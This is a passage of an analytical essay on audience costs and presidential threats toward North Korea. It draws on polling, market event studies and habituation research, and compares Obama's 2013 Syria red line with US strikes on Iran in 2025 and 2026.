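Audience costs can influence a crisis only if leaders and their adversaries expect them. In 2006 Tomz and three Stanford students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons, 47 of whom took part in a version of his experiment. Of the 27 who read about a prime minister who made an empty threat, 59 percent expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of the 20 who read about one who stayed out.

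The 44-point difference is not directly comparable with the 16-point difference among American voters. The politicians were predicting what a majority would think, and the sample was so small that the 95 percent interval runs from 19 to 66 points. Still, they clearly thought that an empty threat was politically risky. If American presidents think the same, that would help explain why they were so vague about the consequences of North Korea's tests.

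But politicians can misread the public. Kertzer and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared 4,852 foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the American public in surveys from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A president whose advisers share this mistake might expect voters to welcome restraint over North Korea more than they would.

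*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,404 Americans. Respondents read about a future dispute over a US military base in a country next to "Country A". In some versions, Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force. The United States kept the base, and Country A did nothing. Respondents then estimated whether Country A's people would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

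They expected his approval to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than if he had made none. The expected penalty was 27 points for a democratic leader and 30 for a dictator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely by 22 points for the democracy and 24 for the dictatorship. These results support the theory's claim that adversaries notice audience costs, but not Fearon's suggestion that these costs are higher in democracies.

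Kim Jong Un has much better information than those respondents, who read about one threat from an imaginary country. He can look at more than thirty years of American statements and what followed them. Ordinary Americans' willingness to believe a first threat is therefore weak evidence of how North Korea's government would judge the latest in a series. Takei and colleagues also deliberately did not separate inconsistency, belligerence and incompetence as reasons for a penalty, since they wanted to know only whether outsiders expect a penalty of any kind.

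In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found plenty of evidence consistent with audience costs, but less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to commit a leader to following through. They also model what happens when the costs are too small to do so.

Suppose a president who would never fight is considering a bluff. If it works, he keeps something worth 50 that he would otherwise lose. If the adversary calls it, the only added loss is an audience cost of 10. Bluffing is then worthwhile if the chance of success is better than 10/(50 + 10), or one in six. With an audience cost of 100, the chance must be better than two in three. In general, for a prize worth v and an audience cost a, the break-even chance is a/(v + a).

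A small penalty for backing down therefore still leaves leaders with a reason to bluff. The adversary knows this and tests more threats, some of which are genuine. This is why, in the model, small audience costs lead to more war than signaling resolve by spending money. Calling a North Korean bomb unacceptable may have been worthwhile for American presidents even if it had only a slight chance of influencing Pyongyang, provided they expected to lose little at home.

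### One story and thirty years of statements

Trager and Vavreck found a 15-point penalty for saying "will not tolerate" and then doing nothing, while presidents' approval hardly moved when North Korea tested its weapons. Part of the difference is that the experiment asked about the president's handling of one crisis, whereas the polls asked about his overall performance. In Trump's 2018 ratings, each point of approval on North Korea corresponded to an estimated 0.3 points of overall approval at most. At that rate, a 15-point loss on the issue would lower overall approval by up to 4.5 points. The polls around the seven crossings show no average loss that large.

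Voters' limited knowledge could explain much of what remains. In an experiment, everyone in the relevant group learns what the president said and then immediately what he failed to do. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, argued that citizens first need a way to learn that a foreign policy has failed, and that democracies differ in how well they provide one. If only one American voter in five had connected a North Korean test with the president's earlier words, the 4.5 points would shrink to 0.9, too little for most polls to detect.

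Real crises also come with far more information than the short stories used in survey experiments. For *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Kertzer and four colleagues repeated and extended several such experiments, varying the amount of detail. Whether the situation was hypothetical made no substantial difference, but adding context weakened the effects. A voter thinking about North Korea in October 2006 might have had in mind Seoul, China, the war in Iraq and Clinton's earlier agreement, all of which were alternatives to Bush's 2003 statement as explanations for what had gone wrong.

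The standard story also has a single president who makes one threat and then backs down. Obama faced tests of weapons that Bush had ruled out, and the experiments do not test whether voters punish a president for failing to enforce his predecessor's words. Voters might regard the commitment as the country's, blame the president who made it, or blame nobody. The stories also don't include a gap of years between the threat and the breach, like the one between Bush's 2003 statement and the first nuclear test.

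Backing down repeatedly could either raise or lower the penalty voters impose. A voter who has heard several presidents call North Korean weapons unacceptable may come to understand the word as a protest rather than a threat, and so see no broken promise when the next test goes unpunished. Another voter might forgive one lapse as bad luck but treat the fifth as proof of weakness. An experiment with a single lapse cannot distinguish these two voters, because both would respond to it in the same way.

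Researchers could test this by describing a real North Korean nuclear test to everyone, reminding some respondents of one earlier presidential statement and others of five. Some statements should come from the president being judged and others from his predecessors. Another group should read about the sanctions that followed. If the reminder of five statements hurt the president's standing more than the reminder of one, forgetting would explain much of why presidents lost little support. If it hurt less, voters had probably stopped taking such statements as promises.

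## Why each new test drew less attention and less blame

A North Korean test can damage a president's standing only if voters notice it and hold him responsible. Voters who have stopped following North Korea will not punish him for its sixth nuclear test, and neither will those who follow it closely but blame an earlier president. In the school example, some parents never hear that pupils are still using phones, and others blame the previous principal for letting phones into the building. The polling evidence is fairly good on attention but much thinner on blame.

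### Worry and salience

Gallup has tracked American views of North Korea with two questions that get very different answers. In one, respondents name the country they consider the greatest enemy of the United States. In the other, they hear a list of possible threats to US vital interests over the next ten years and say whether each is critical. Most of the figures below come from one survey, reported in Gallup (2024) for the enemy question and Gallup (2024) for the threat question. The enemy figures for 2001 to 2008 come from Gallup's *North Korea Drops Out of Top Three U.S. “Enemies”*, and the 2012 figure comes from Gallup (2018).

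| February of | North Korea is the greatest enemy (%) | Its nuclear weapons are a critical threat (%) | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2 | – | Bush had just taken office |
| 2005 | 22 | – | Bush's "axis of evil" speech in 2002 |
| 2007 | 18 | – | First nuclear test, October 2006 |
| 2008 | 9 | – | Agreements with North Korea over the past year |
| 2012 | 10 | – | No nuclear test since May 2009 |
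| 2013 | – | 83 | Third nuclear test, two days after the poll |
| 2014 | 16 | – | No nuclear test for a year |
| 2016 | 16 | – | Fourth nuclear test, a month before |
| 2018 | 51 | 82 | ICBM tests, sixth nuclear test, "fire and fury" |
| 2019 | 14 | 79 | Trump's first meeting with Kim, June 2018 |
| 2021 | 9 | 77 | No nuclear or ICBM test since 2017 |
| 2022 | 6 | 78 | No nuclear or ICBM test since 2017 |
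| 2023 | 7 | 73 | ICBM launches resumed in 2022 |
| 2024 | 4 | 73 | No nuclear test since 2017 |

The share of Americans who saw North Korea as a critical threat was almost the same in 2013 and 2018, while the share who named it as the greatest enemy rose from 10 percent in 2012 to 51 percent in 2018, then fell to 14 percent a year later. The enemy question is the better guide to salience, meaning how much an issue is on voters' minds when they judge a president, because respondents have to think of North Korea themselves, whereas the interviewer mentions it in the threat question.

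The numbers also differ because respondents can call every item on the list critical but can name only one greatest enemy. Fewer people therefore name North Korea when Russia or China seems more menacing. In 2024, 73 percent called North Korea's weapons a critical threat and 4 percent named it the greatest enemy, so roughly seven in ten Americans thought the weapons were critical but named another country or none. Voters face a similar choice at an election because they have many complaints but only one vote.

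Gallup did not ask its threat question between 2013 and 2018, so its figures make worry look steadier than it was. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research institute, asked a similar question every year from 2015. The trend tables in its *Americans Sound the Alarm over Corruption and Democratic Erosion* (2025) show that the share who saw North Korea's nuclear program as a critical threat rose from 60 percent in 2016 to 75 percent in 2017, fell to 59 percent in 2018, and was 49 percent in 2025. That share never fell below about half the public, while the share naming North Korea as the greatest enemy fell by more than nine tenths between 2018 and 2024.

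The ten-point fall in Gallup's threat figure for North Korea between 2013 and 2023 is too large to be sampling error, but it may have little to do with North Korea. Over the same period, the share of Americans who saw international terrorism as a critical threat fell by 13 points, and the share who said the same of Iran's nuclear weapons fell by nine, a shared decline that Younis notes in *In U.S., Cyberdisruption Most Critical Threat*. Americans still care about nuclear weapons in general. In 2026, eight in ten told Gallup that preventing their spread was a very important foreign policy goal, according to Semafor's *Americans see thwarting nuclear weapons as top US priority* (2026).

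### Whether tests or presidents drew attention to North Korea

Nuclear tests did not consistently make North Korea more salient to Americans, judging by the share who named it as the United States' greatest enemy. That share was 18 percent four months after the first test, lower than in February 2005, before any nuclear test. It was 16 percent a month after the fourth test in 2016, the same as in 2014, when there had been no test for a year. North Korea still topped the list in 2016, but only because opinion was so divided. Its share was the lowest Gallup had ever recorded for a leading country.

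The large changes came when American presidents changed how they spoke about North Korea. Gallup connected the rise from 2 percent in 2001 to 22 percent in 2005 with Bush's "axis of evil" speech, which grouped North Korea with Iran and Iraq. It connected the fall to 9 percent in 2008 with diplomatic agreements. In 2018 it noted that the 51 percent reading followed months of heated rhetoric between Trump and Kim. When the figure dropped to 14 percent, Gallup linked the change to Trump's efforts to defuse tensions. North Korea kept its weapons throughout and continued to produce material for more.

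These are Gallup's interpretations, and other events happened at the same times. North Korea's confrontation with Washington over its nuclear program had worsened by 2003, so the "axis of evil" speech may not explain all of the first rise. In 2017 North Korea tested its first ICBMs and its sixth nuclear device in the same months that Trump threatened it. In 2018 it stopped both kinds of test as Trump began to negotiate. Either North Korea's actions or Trump's could have moved the polls in those years.

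The resumption of ICBM launches in 2022 helps to separate the effect of the missiles from that of the confrontation between the leaders. The missiles were of the class that had alarmed Americans in 2017, but Biden answered with sanctions and exercises rather than threats of "fire and fury", and the share of Americans naming North Korea as the greatest enemy went from 6 percent to 7. This suggests that Americans had been responding more to the confrontation than to the missiles. But this is only one comparison, Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and the missiles were no longer new.

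The fall after the summits extended beyond Trump's supporters. Armstrong, in *US citizens more scared of Russia than North Korea*, reported that 17 percent of Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans named North Korea in 2019. The national figure had been 51 percent a year earlier, so many Democrats must have changed their answer too, although few of them can have taken their opinions from Trump. He may have influenced them indirectly, by replacing threats of war in the news with pictures of handshakes.

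A president can therefore reduce the risk of an audience cost by saying little when North Korea tests a weapon. Trump did the opposite in 2017. He made North Korea the country Americans feared most, which made voters more likely than at any time in thirty years to notice that he had not stopped its missiles. In 2018 he replaced the confrontation with summits, and most of the attention faded before the November midterm elections or soon after.

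### How investors in Seoul reacted

South Korean share prices are another measure of how seriously people took each test. Seoul would suffer first in a war, and investors who underestimate the danger lose money. Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies. They use share movements in New York and Tokyo to predict how much South Korean shares should have moved on a given day, subtract that prediction from the actual movement, and add up the differences over several days around the event.

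Kim and Roland (2011), in *Are the Markets Afraid of Kim Jong-Il?*, applied this method to 20 events between 2000 and 2008, including summits, naval clashes and the first nuclear test. They looked for effects of each event on South Korean shares, government bonds and the won. Only nine of the 60 combinations of event and market showed a significant effect at the 10 percent level, the loosest standard they used. Chance alone would produce about six, and probably more, because they counted an effect if any one of five days was significant.

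The first nuclear test was one of the exceptions. Shares fell on the day of the test and the day after, and the won lost 1.6 percent. Kim and Roland thought foreign speculators might explain the fall in the won, since a few large traders could move South Korea's fairly small currency market. Good news had a bigger effect. Shares had gained a cumulative 6.5 percent more than expected by the day in April 2000 when the two Koreas announced their first summit. Even firms with business in North Korea, such as a fertilizer exporter and a clothing company with a factory there, showed no significant reaction to the events.

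Kim and Roland concluded that investors had never believed North Korea would attack, because its economy could not sustain a war and retaliation would destroy its government. If investors had instead become habituated to provocations, they should have reacted strongly to the early events and less to the later ones, but shares showed no significant reaction to a naval battle in June 2002 or a cruise missile test in February 2003. However, South Koreans had already lived with provocations for half a century by 2000, so the study may have begun too late to observe habituation.

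Investors may also have felt some fear even if prices moved little. Suppose a war would wipe out half the value of South Korean shares, and a nuclear test raises the chance of war by one percentage point. Prices should then fall by 0.5 percent, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements. The event studies can rule out that investors thought each test made war much more likely, but they can't rule out that investors saw a slight increase in the risk.

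The evidence for a declining reaction is stronger for nuclear tests alone. Ferrier (2016), in *Provoking the Market*, compared the first four. After the 2006 and 2009 tests, the main share index took five business days to return to its earlier level, and its range between high and low on the day of each test was more than three times the recent average. In 2013 the index recovered in less than a day, and its daily range was normal. The range was also normal in January 2016. The index took longer to recover then, but most observers blamed a fall in the Chinese currency.

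Long-range rocket launches do not show the same decline, because investors hardly reacted to the first one. Of the launches Ferrier examined between 1998 and 2012, only the one in July 2006 coincided with a fall in both shares and the won. North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island in 2010, which killed civilians, had a larger effect than the clashes that killed only soldiers, and the index took seven days to recover. Ferrier argues that investors respond to events outside the normal pattern. On this view, repetition makes an event part of the pattern, but a new kind of attack can still cause alarm.

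Four tests are a small sample, and other researchers have found that North Korea continued to affect prices. Lee found in *Impact of North Korea's Nuclear Test on Stock Market Small* that stocks typically lost about 1 percent after the six nuclear tests and recovered within about a week. Dijkstra found in a student thesis that Japanese and South Korean shares lost value after nuclear tests but not after Kim Jong Un's missile threats, perhaps because investors had come to treat the threats as false alarms.

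Jung, Lee and Lee (2021), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Stock Returns*, avoided having to choose which events to study. They searched 18 South Korean newspapers and broadcasters for articles about tension or reconciliation with the North, and built a monthly index, starting in 1995, of how far bad news outweighed good. Share returns were lower when the index rose. The index also rose sharply around nuclear tests and missile launches, so South Korean journalists still treated them as major news.

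Jung and colleagues also summarize work by In Huh and Ju Hyun Pyun, who used Google searches about the North Korean nuclear threat to measure public attention. Huh and Pyun suggested that the threat affected South Korean markets less after the first nuclear test. Together with Ferrier's comparison, this makes some decline in investors' reactions likely. But people can keep reading about an event after they stop selling shares over it, and none of these studies measured Americans' attention.

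### Habituation, learning and competing news

Habituation is the simplest explanation for fading attention, but it is hard to tell apart from learning. People who are habituated respond less because tests have become familiar, whether or not the tests are dangerous. If they have instead learned that earlier tests did no visible harm, they would respond strongly again given reason to expect harm from the next one.

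Suppose a voter in 2006 thinks it equally likely that every nuclear test has a 20 percent chance of leading to war and that tests never lead to war. She therefore puts the danger from the first test at 10 percent. After six tests without a war, she thinks the first view has only about a 21 percent chance of being right, because six peaceful tests in a row would have been unlikely if it were true. Her estimate of the danger from a seventh test falls to about 4 percent.

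This voter has good reason to pay less attention to tests, but she has learned nothing reassuring about what 60 warheads would do in a war. She could tell Gallup that North Korea's weapons are a critical threat and still not think of North Korea when asked about enemies. Learning therefore fits the two series well, and better than simple habituation does, since one might expect people who had grown used to the weapons to stop calling them a critical threat.

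Neither explains the jump to 51 percent, which came after five earlier nuclear tests. Novelty might explain it, since North Korea had never flown a missile that could reach the United States until July 2017, and even a habituated public can react to something new. Trump's threats are the other obvious possible explanation, and the Gallup polls cannot separate the two.

Competing news probably explains part of the later decline. In February 2019 mentions of Russia were 13 points higher than a year earlier and mentions of China were ten points higher, which together account for well over half of North Korea's loss. Fear of North Korea must also have eased somewhat, since neither rival had become so much more dangerous in twelve months. Between 2023 and 2024 mentions of China and Russia fell by nine and six points, but Gallup reported that North Korea's share continued to dwindle, while Iran's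 rose by seven points.

### What experiments on shifting standards can add

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues studied how people's standards change when they see more or fewer examples of something. Participants looked at 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. Warnings, instructions to be consistent and payment for consistency did not prevent this. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare.

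When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common in an experiment, participants became less likely to call a dot blue. By analogy, an American who had watched North Korea fire dozens of missiles might stop counting a short-range launch as a provocation. The study's better-known main result, that participants called more dots blue as blue dots became rarer, fits less well because North Korean provocations became more common between 2006 and 2017.

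The analogy works only for borderline cases. Participants in these experiments changed their judgments of ambiguous dots but kept calling the very blue ones blue, and a nuclear explosion is like a very blue dot. The experiments also lasted minutes, while North Korea's tests were months or years apart. The effect may also be small outside the laboratory. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar but small shift in judgments of psychiatric symptoms. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people searching for rare targets often become less willing to report them, the reverse of Levari's result, and that feedback on their answers can determine which way they shift.

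North Korea's long pause in nuclear testing after 2017 also allows a rough check of whether Levari's main result applies here. If it did, Americans should have become more easily alarmed by lesser weapons as nuclear tests disappeared from the news, but Gallup's figures barely changed after the launches of 2022.

Research on the weather is closer to the North Korean case because it followed people over years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analyzed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016. They compared the number of posts about the weather in each county each week with how unusual the temperature was and how long the county had been having such temperatures. People commented on unusual cold at first but stopped after about five years of it. They seemed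 to base their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures kept making people's posts more negative long after people had stopped commenting on the weather. Gallup found a similar pattern on North Korea after 2018, when few Americans named it as the greatest enemy but most still saw its weapons as a critical threat.

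But the mechanism may be different. People feel cold weather every day, but they learn of an underground explosion in North Korea only from the news. If journalists or presidents talk about it less, people will too, even if their standards haven't changed. Six nuclear tests in eleven years are also much less continuous than five cold winters in a row.

If people judge nuclear tests against the previous two to eight years, a seventh test now would seem extraordinary, because the last one was more than nine years ago and habituation from the 2006 to 2017 tests would have worn off. If people instead learned from those six tests that testing does not start a war, their reaction would depend less on how much time had passed. A new test could therefore help show which explanation is right, unless the president's own threats obscured the difference.

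Gradual change is also harder to see than a change from no to yes. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed some participants a graph of a town's winter temperatures and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, so a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes a follow-up experiment in which people who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, even though the change had been gradual.

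North Korea's first nuclear test was a change from no to yes, and so, roughly, was its first ICBM flight. The arsenal's growth from one or two bombs to around 60 was gradual, like a slow rise in temperature, and there was no single day on which it became news. Presidents had also phrased their limits as yes or no. Once North Korea was plainly a nuclear-armed state, another warhead could not noticeably break Bush's promise. Liu and colleagues studied people looking at a whole graph at once, so their experiment cannot show how people who lived through the change would react, but it suggests why the arsenal could grow so much with so little public response.

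### Who would press the charge

Even an attentive voter may not blame the president. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) treats audience costs as the punishment citizens impose for policies they would reject if they knew as much as their leaders do. Citizens can learn about a policy from the government and the opposition, both of which may mislead them for political advantage, or from the media, whose reports are imperfect and may be biased. If no source convinces them that a policy has failed, they have no reason to punish anyone.

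Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argued that audience costs can make a threat credible only where the press is effective and independent. In later work, they added the number of major parties as a factor. More parties usually mean more opposition and more politicians publicly exposing a leader's mistakes, but this helps only if most citizens have access to the media that carry the criticism. In their statistical tests, leaders of countries with more parties and wide media access had more success with their threats.

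The United States has an independent press that almost all its citizens can follow, and reporters questioned Bush about his earlier statements two days after the first nuclear test. But the country has only two major parties, and both have held the presidency while North Korea built its arsenal. A third party with no record to defend could have attacked both for issuing warnings they did not enforce. If either major party made that attack, the other could point to its record of doing the same.

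The opposition also needs an alternative that its own supporters want. Days after the sixth nuclear test, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor military action if peaceful means failed. Eighty-two percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats said yes. The voters most likely to be disappointed that Trump did not attack were therefore Republicans, who were the least inclined to punish him. Democratic voters were eager to criticize Trump, but most would not have wanted their politicians to argue that he should have started a war.

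The incentives were different under Obama. In June 2009, weeks after the second test, about two thirds of Republicans saw North Korea as a direct threat to American security, compared with fewer than half of Democrats, according to Gallup's *Americans View North Korea as Greater Threat Than Iran*. Republican politicians had worried supporters and a Democratic president to blame. But Bush had made the promise that was broken, and he had responded to the first test much as Obama did to the second.

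### How the parties shared the blame

In the first presidential debate of 2004, the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, said that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons while Bush was president and refusing to talk to it directly. Bush replied that direct talks had already failed, because North Korea had broken its agreement with Clinton, and that talks including China would work better. Kerry was accusing Bush of incompetence, not of failing to carry out a threat, and he proposed more diplomacy.

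The parties repeated the argument when North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. Hillary Clinton and other Democrats blamed Bush's policies, and the Republican senator John McCain answered that Bill Clinton's 1994 agreement had been a failure. Each side had a reasonable case, because North Korea had cheated on Clinton's agreement and had made and tested a bomb under Bush. A voter who heard both could easily conclude that the problem was too old and too difficult to be one president's fault.

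Such quarrels might still have hurt Bush by keeping the test in the news. But they drew attention to whether negotiating in 1994 had been a mistake, rather than to the gap between "will not be tolerated" and his response. Blame for refusing direct talks was not an audience cost, because it was a criticism of his policy and not of his failure to act on what he had said.

Each new president has also had more predecessors to blame. On 19 August 2026, Trump told reporters that Kim had 57 "very powerful" nuclear weapons and that others should never have let him get them, according to Reuters' *Trump says N. Korea has 57 nuclear weapons, plans to meet Kim* (2026). "If I were president, I wouldn't have allowed it," he added. Trump was president in 2017, when North Korea flew its first ICBMs and conducted its most recent nuclear test, and he had said beforehand that North Korea would not get a weapon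 able to reach America.

Trump could fairly say that North Korea had the bomb, though not ICBMs, before he first took office. Voters who remember 2017 mainly for the summits that followed may not make that distinction, and Democrats who raise it have to explain what Obama did about four nuclear tests and what Biden did about the missile launches of 2022. Trump had also just ordered the Pentagon to cut short exercises with South Korea because they sent a hostile message to North Korea, which he called "unthreatening and respectful", so it would be an odd time to attack him for having been too weak to threaten it.

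### How inattention and shared blame shrink the penalty

Together, these two problems could make an audience cost much smaller. Suppose a president loses 15 points of approval among people who notice the crossing and blame him. If 30 percent of the public notice, and 40 percent of those people blame him rather than someone else, his approval across the whole public falls by only 15 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 1.8 points.

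The 15-point penalty for "will not tolerate" comes from Trager and Vavreck, who used a story with no earlier president to share the blame. The other two figures are only illustrative. Pew found that 45 percent followed the 2006 test very closely, which is probably an upper limit for n, since fewer would have connected the test with Bush's words. The share of that smaller group who blamed Bush, rather than Clinton or Kim, is a guess.

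| Share of the public who notice | 20% of them blame the president | 40% blame him | 80% blame him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 60% | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |

These are losses in approval of how the president handles North Korea. At the ratio estimated from Trump's 2018 ratings, a loss of 1.8 points would lower his overall approval by at most about half a point, which is too little for ordinary polls to detect.

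The calculation also treats the people who notice as typical voters. Those who follow foreign news closely may have stronger party loyalties, so a broken threat would change fewer of their minds and the 15-point figure would be too high. An opposition party with a clean record could make the loss larger. If it repeated the president's words until 60 percent of the public knew about the broken threat, and 80 percent of those people blamed him, he would lose 7.2 points on the issue, four times the original estimate.

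## How Syria in 2013 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 compare

North Korea may be a special case, because its artillery aimed at Seoul gave every president a reason for restraint that voters could easily understand. Syria posed no comparable threat to an American ally when Barack Obama let his "red line" against chemical weapons there lapse in 2013. No president has used force to stop North Korea from getting a nuclear weapon, but Donald Trump did so against Iran, first in June 2025 and then in a war that began in February 2026. Syria helps to show whether voters are forgiving when a president has a weaker excuse, and Iran shows what a president can lose by enforcing a line.

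### Obama's red line in Syria

At an unscheduled news conference on 20 August 2012, seventeen months into Syria's civil war, Obama said that a red line for the United States would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this "would change my calculus" (transcript quoted by The World, 2012).

Obama's 2012 warning to Syria was fairly clear about the prohibited act, although it didn't define how many weapons made "a bunch". The only consequence it stated was a change in his thinking. But the Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) described the warning as a line for US military intervention. The White House later made the wording firmer, writing to Senators John McCain and Carl Levin in April 2013 that any use of chemical weapons was a red line, with no mention of quantity.

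On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 people, by the US government's count. Ten days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike the Syrian government but would first ask Congress to approve. Neither chamber held a full vote. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Obama did not attack.

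Americans had been more willing to enforce the line before Syria clearly crossed it. Earlier in 2013, Pew Research Center's *Modest Support for Military Force if Syria Used Chemical Weapons* found 45 percent in favor of military action by the United States and its allies if the use of such weapons was confirmed, and 31 percent against. In September, Gallup's *U.S. Support for Action in Syria Is Low vs. Past Conflicts* found 36 percent in favor of American action and 51 percent against. The wording may explain part of the change, since the Pew question mentioned allies. A Gallup survey that May had also found a much larger majority against intervening, 68 to 24 percent. Still, a president who had relied on the Pew result would have lacked that support in September.

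Obama's request to Congress does not seem to have caused the opposition to strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations noted at the time that far more people opposed strikes than supported them, both in Gallup's poll, which began after he announced the request, and in other polls that had begun earlier. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 39 percent of men and 19 percent of women favored air strikes. In Marist Poll's *Syria Viewed as Threat* (2013), only 21 percent thought limited strikes would improve the situation in the region. Most people did not want Congress to approve the strikes, but opinion was divided on what to do if it did.

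The share of Americans satisfied with Obama's handling of the Syria crisis was 41 percent in a poll from 30 August to 2 September, 33 percent a week later, and 35 percent in a poll ending on 10 September, according to Ipsos (2013). The timing of this 6 to 8 point drop is wrong for an audience cost, because Obama was still asking Congress to let him attack, and the agreement that ended the threat came four days after the last poll. The drop fits a belligerence cost, the penalty for threatening force at all, at least as well.

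Pew Research Center's *Public Backs Diplomatic Approach in Syria, But Distrusts Syria and Russia* (2013) found that the agreement was popular, although only 26 percent thought Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Many Americans therefore preferred a deal they expected to fail over an attack that would have kept Obama's word. Those who favored an attack mostly told Gallup that chemical weapons were unacceptable, or that the United States needed to prevent their use or stop the killing. These reasons would apply whether or not a president had drawn a red line.

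Obama's overall approval in Gallup's polls was in the mid-40s in both August and September 2013, so the lapse did little visible damage. His approval was 42 percent at the 2014 midterm elections, according to Public Opinion Strategies' *2026 Midterm Elections Overview* (2026), about the same as in December 2013. His party lost the Senate, but by then he was bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, and voters had other complaints, including his health care law. The approval polls look much like those taken around the North Korean tests.

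### Why critics remembered Syria

Obama's reputation suffered more than his approval. The Patriot Post's *Where the Red Line Came From Before It Was Crossed* (2015), a conservative opinion column, predicted that historians would surely call his failure to follow through "one costly error". Critics still use "red line" as shorthand for weakness, but few remember that Bush said a nuclear-armed North Korea "will not be tolerated". Bush's statement was stronger than Obama's warning that the use of chemical weapons would change his calculus.

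The phrase was short and easy to repeat, and Obama was responsible for both the threat and the response, since Syria carried out the Damascus attack a year and a day after he drew the line, while he was still president. With North Korea, by contrast, Bush could blame Clinton's agreement, and Obama faced tests of weapons that Bush had ruled out. The Damascus attack also produced videos of dead and dying people, including children, whereas an underground nuclear test produces a seismograph reading.

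Obama then made the lapse more conspicuous by announcing that he had decided to strike. No president announced a decision to bomb North Korea and then failed to carry it out. By asking Congress to authorize the strike, Obama also started a national debate about whether to enforce the line. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and both parties were split. Members could accuse him of weakness if they wanted a strike or of making a reckless threat if they opposed one, and neither group had to defend a similar promise of its own.

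Obama also had a weaker excuse than presidents have had with North Korea. Syria could not have destroyed an allied capital in retaliation, so restraint looked more like a choice. The deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons gave him a good answer for a while, but Syria had not given them all up. It used sarin again in April 2017, and Trump responded by firing cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, so critics could compare the two presidents' responses directly.

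These differences explain why the charge lasted among politicians and commentators, but they do not show that many voters agreed strongly enough to change their vote. A president who cares about his place in history may still want to avoid such a charge, so the red line could have made later presidents more careful about their words even if Obama lost no votes over it.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

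Clinton said in 1993 that North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb. In November 2026, Trump explained to reporters why he had gone to war with Iran, saying "You can't let Iran have a nuclear weapon" (Farrow, Guskin and Pereira, 2026, *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans’ midterms defeat*). The aims were almost identical, but Iran did not yet have a bomb. Trump was trying to stop Iran from getting one, whereas a president who attacked North Korea after 2006 would have been punishing it for already having done so.

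On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar, killing nobody, and a ceasefire followed within two days. A CNN poll just afterwards found that 56 percent of Americans disapproved of the strikes and 44 percent approved. Trump's approval in Reuters/Ipsos polls went from 42 percent before the strikes to 41 percent after, a change well within sampling error.

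The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. James Acton had warned that bombing North Korea once might not be enough, and bombing Iran once was not.

Americans split in the same way as in 2025. PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reports that 56 percent opposed the military action and 44 percent supported it in a survey from its first week. Support had hardly changed since January, before the attack, so there was no sign of the usual wartime rally behind a president. Only 36 percent approved of Trump's handling of Iran in the same survey, according to Marist Poll's *War with Iran, March 2026* (2026).

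Support then mostly declined, but slowly. In March, Pew Research Center found that 59 percent thought the decision to use force was wrong and 38 percent thought it was right, and its survey a month later found the same figures. Hogenboom-Jones's *Approval of Iran War in Historical Context* reports that Gallup found 34 percent approval of the military action in the first half of June. By August, support was 31 percent in a poll covered by The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump approval at record low*. The pollsters asked different questions, so the decline from 44 to 31 percent is approximate.

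In August 2025, two months after the first strikes, Pew also found that 44 percent of Americans were confident Trump could make good decisions about Iran. By late March 2026 that had fallen to about a third, according to WDEF's *Fewer Americans have confidence in Trump on Iran decisions than last year*. The war lost him some trust in his own party too, with confidence among Republicans falling from 78 percent to roughly two thirds.

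The war's effect on Trump's overall approval is harder to measure. An AP-NORC poll in June put his approval at 37 percent, unchanged from the previous poll, Newsday reported. *War with No Rally* (2026), a University of Maryland analysis, describes it as falling again in late July, after heavier fighting killed several Americans. In August it was at a record low. *War with No Rally* concludes that nobody can neatly isolate the war's effect, because Trump had also imposed large tariffs and his immigration enforcement had turned violent against American protesters.

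### The war in the midterm elections

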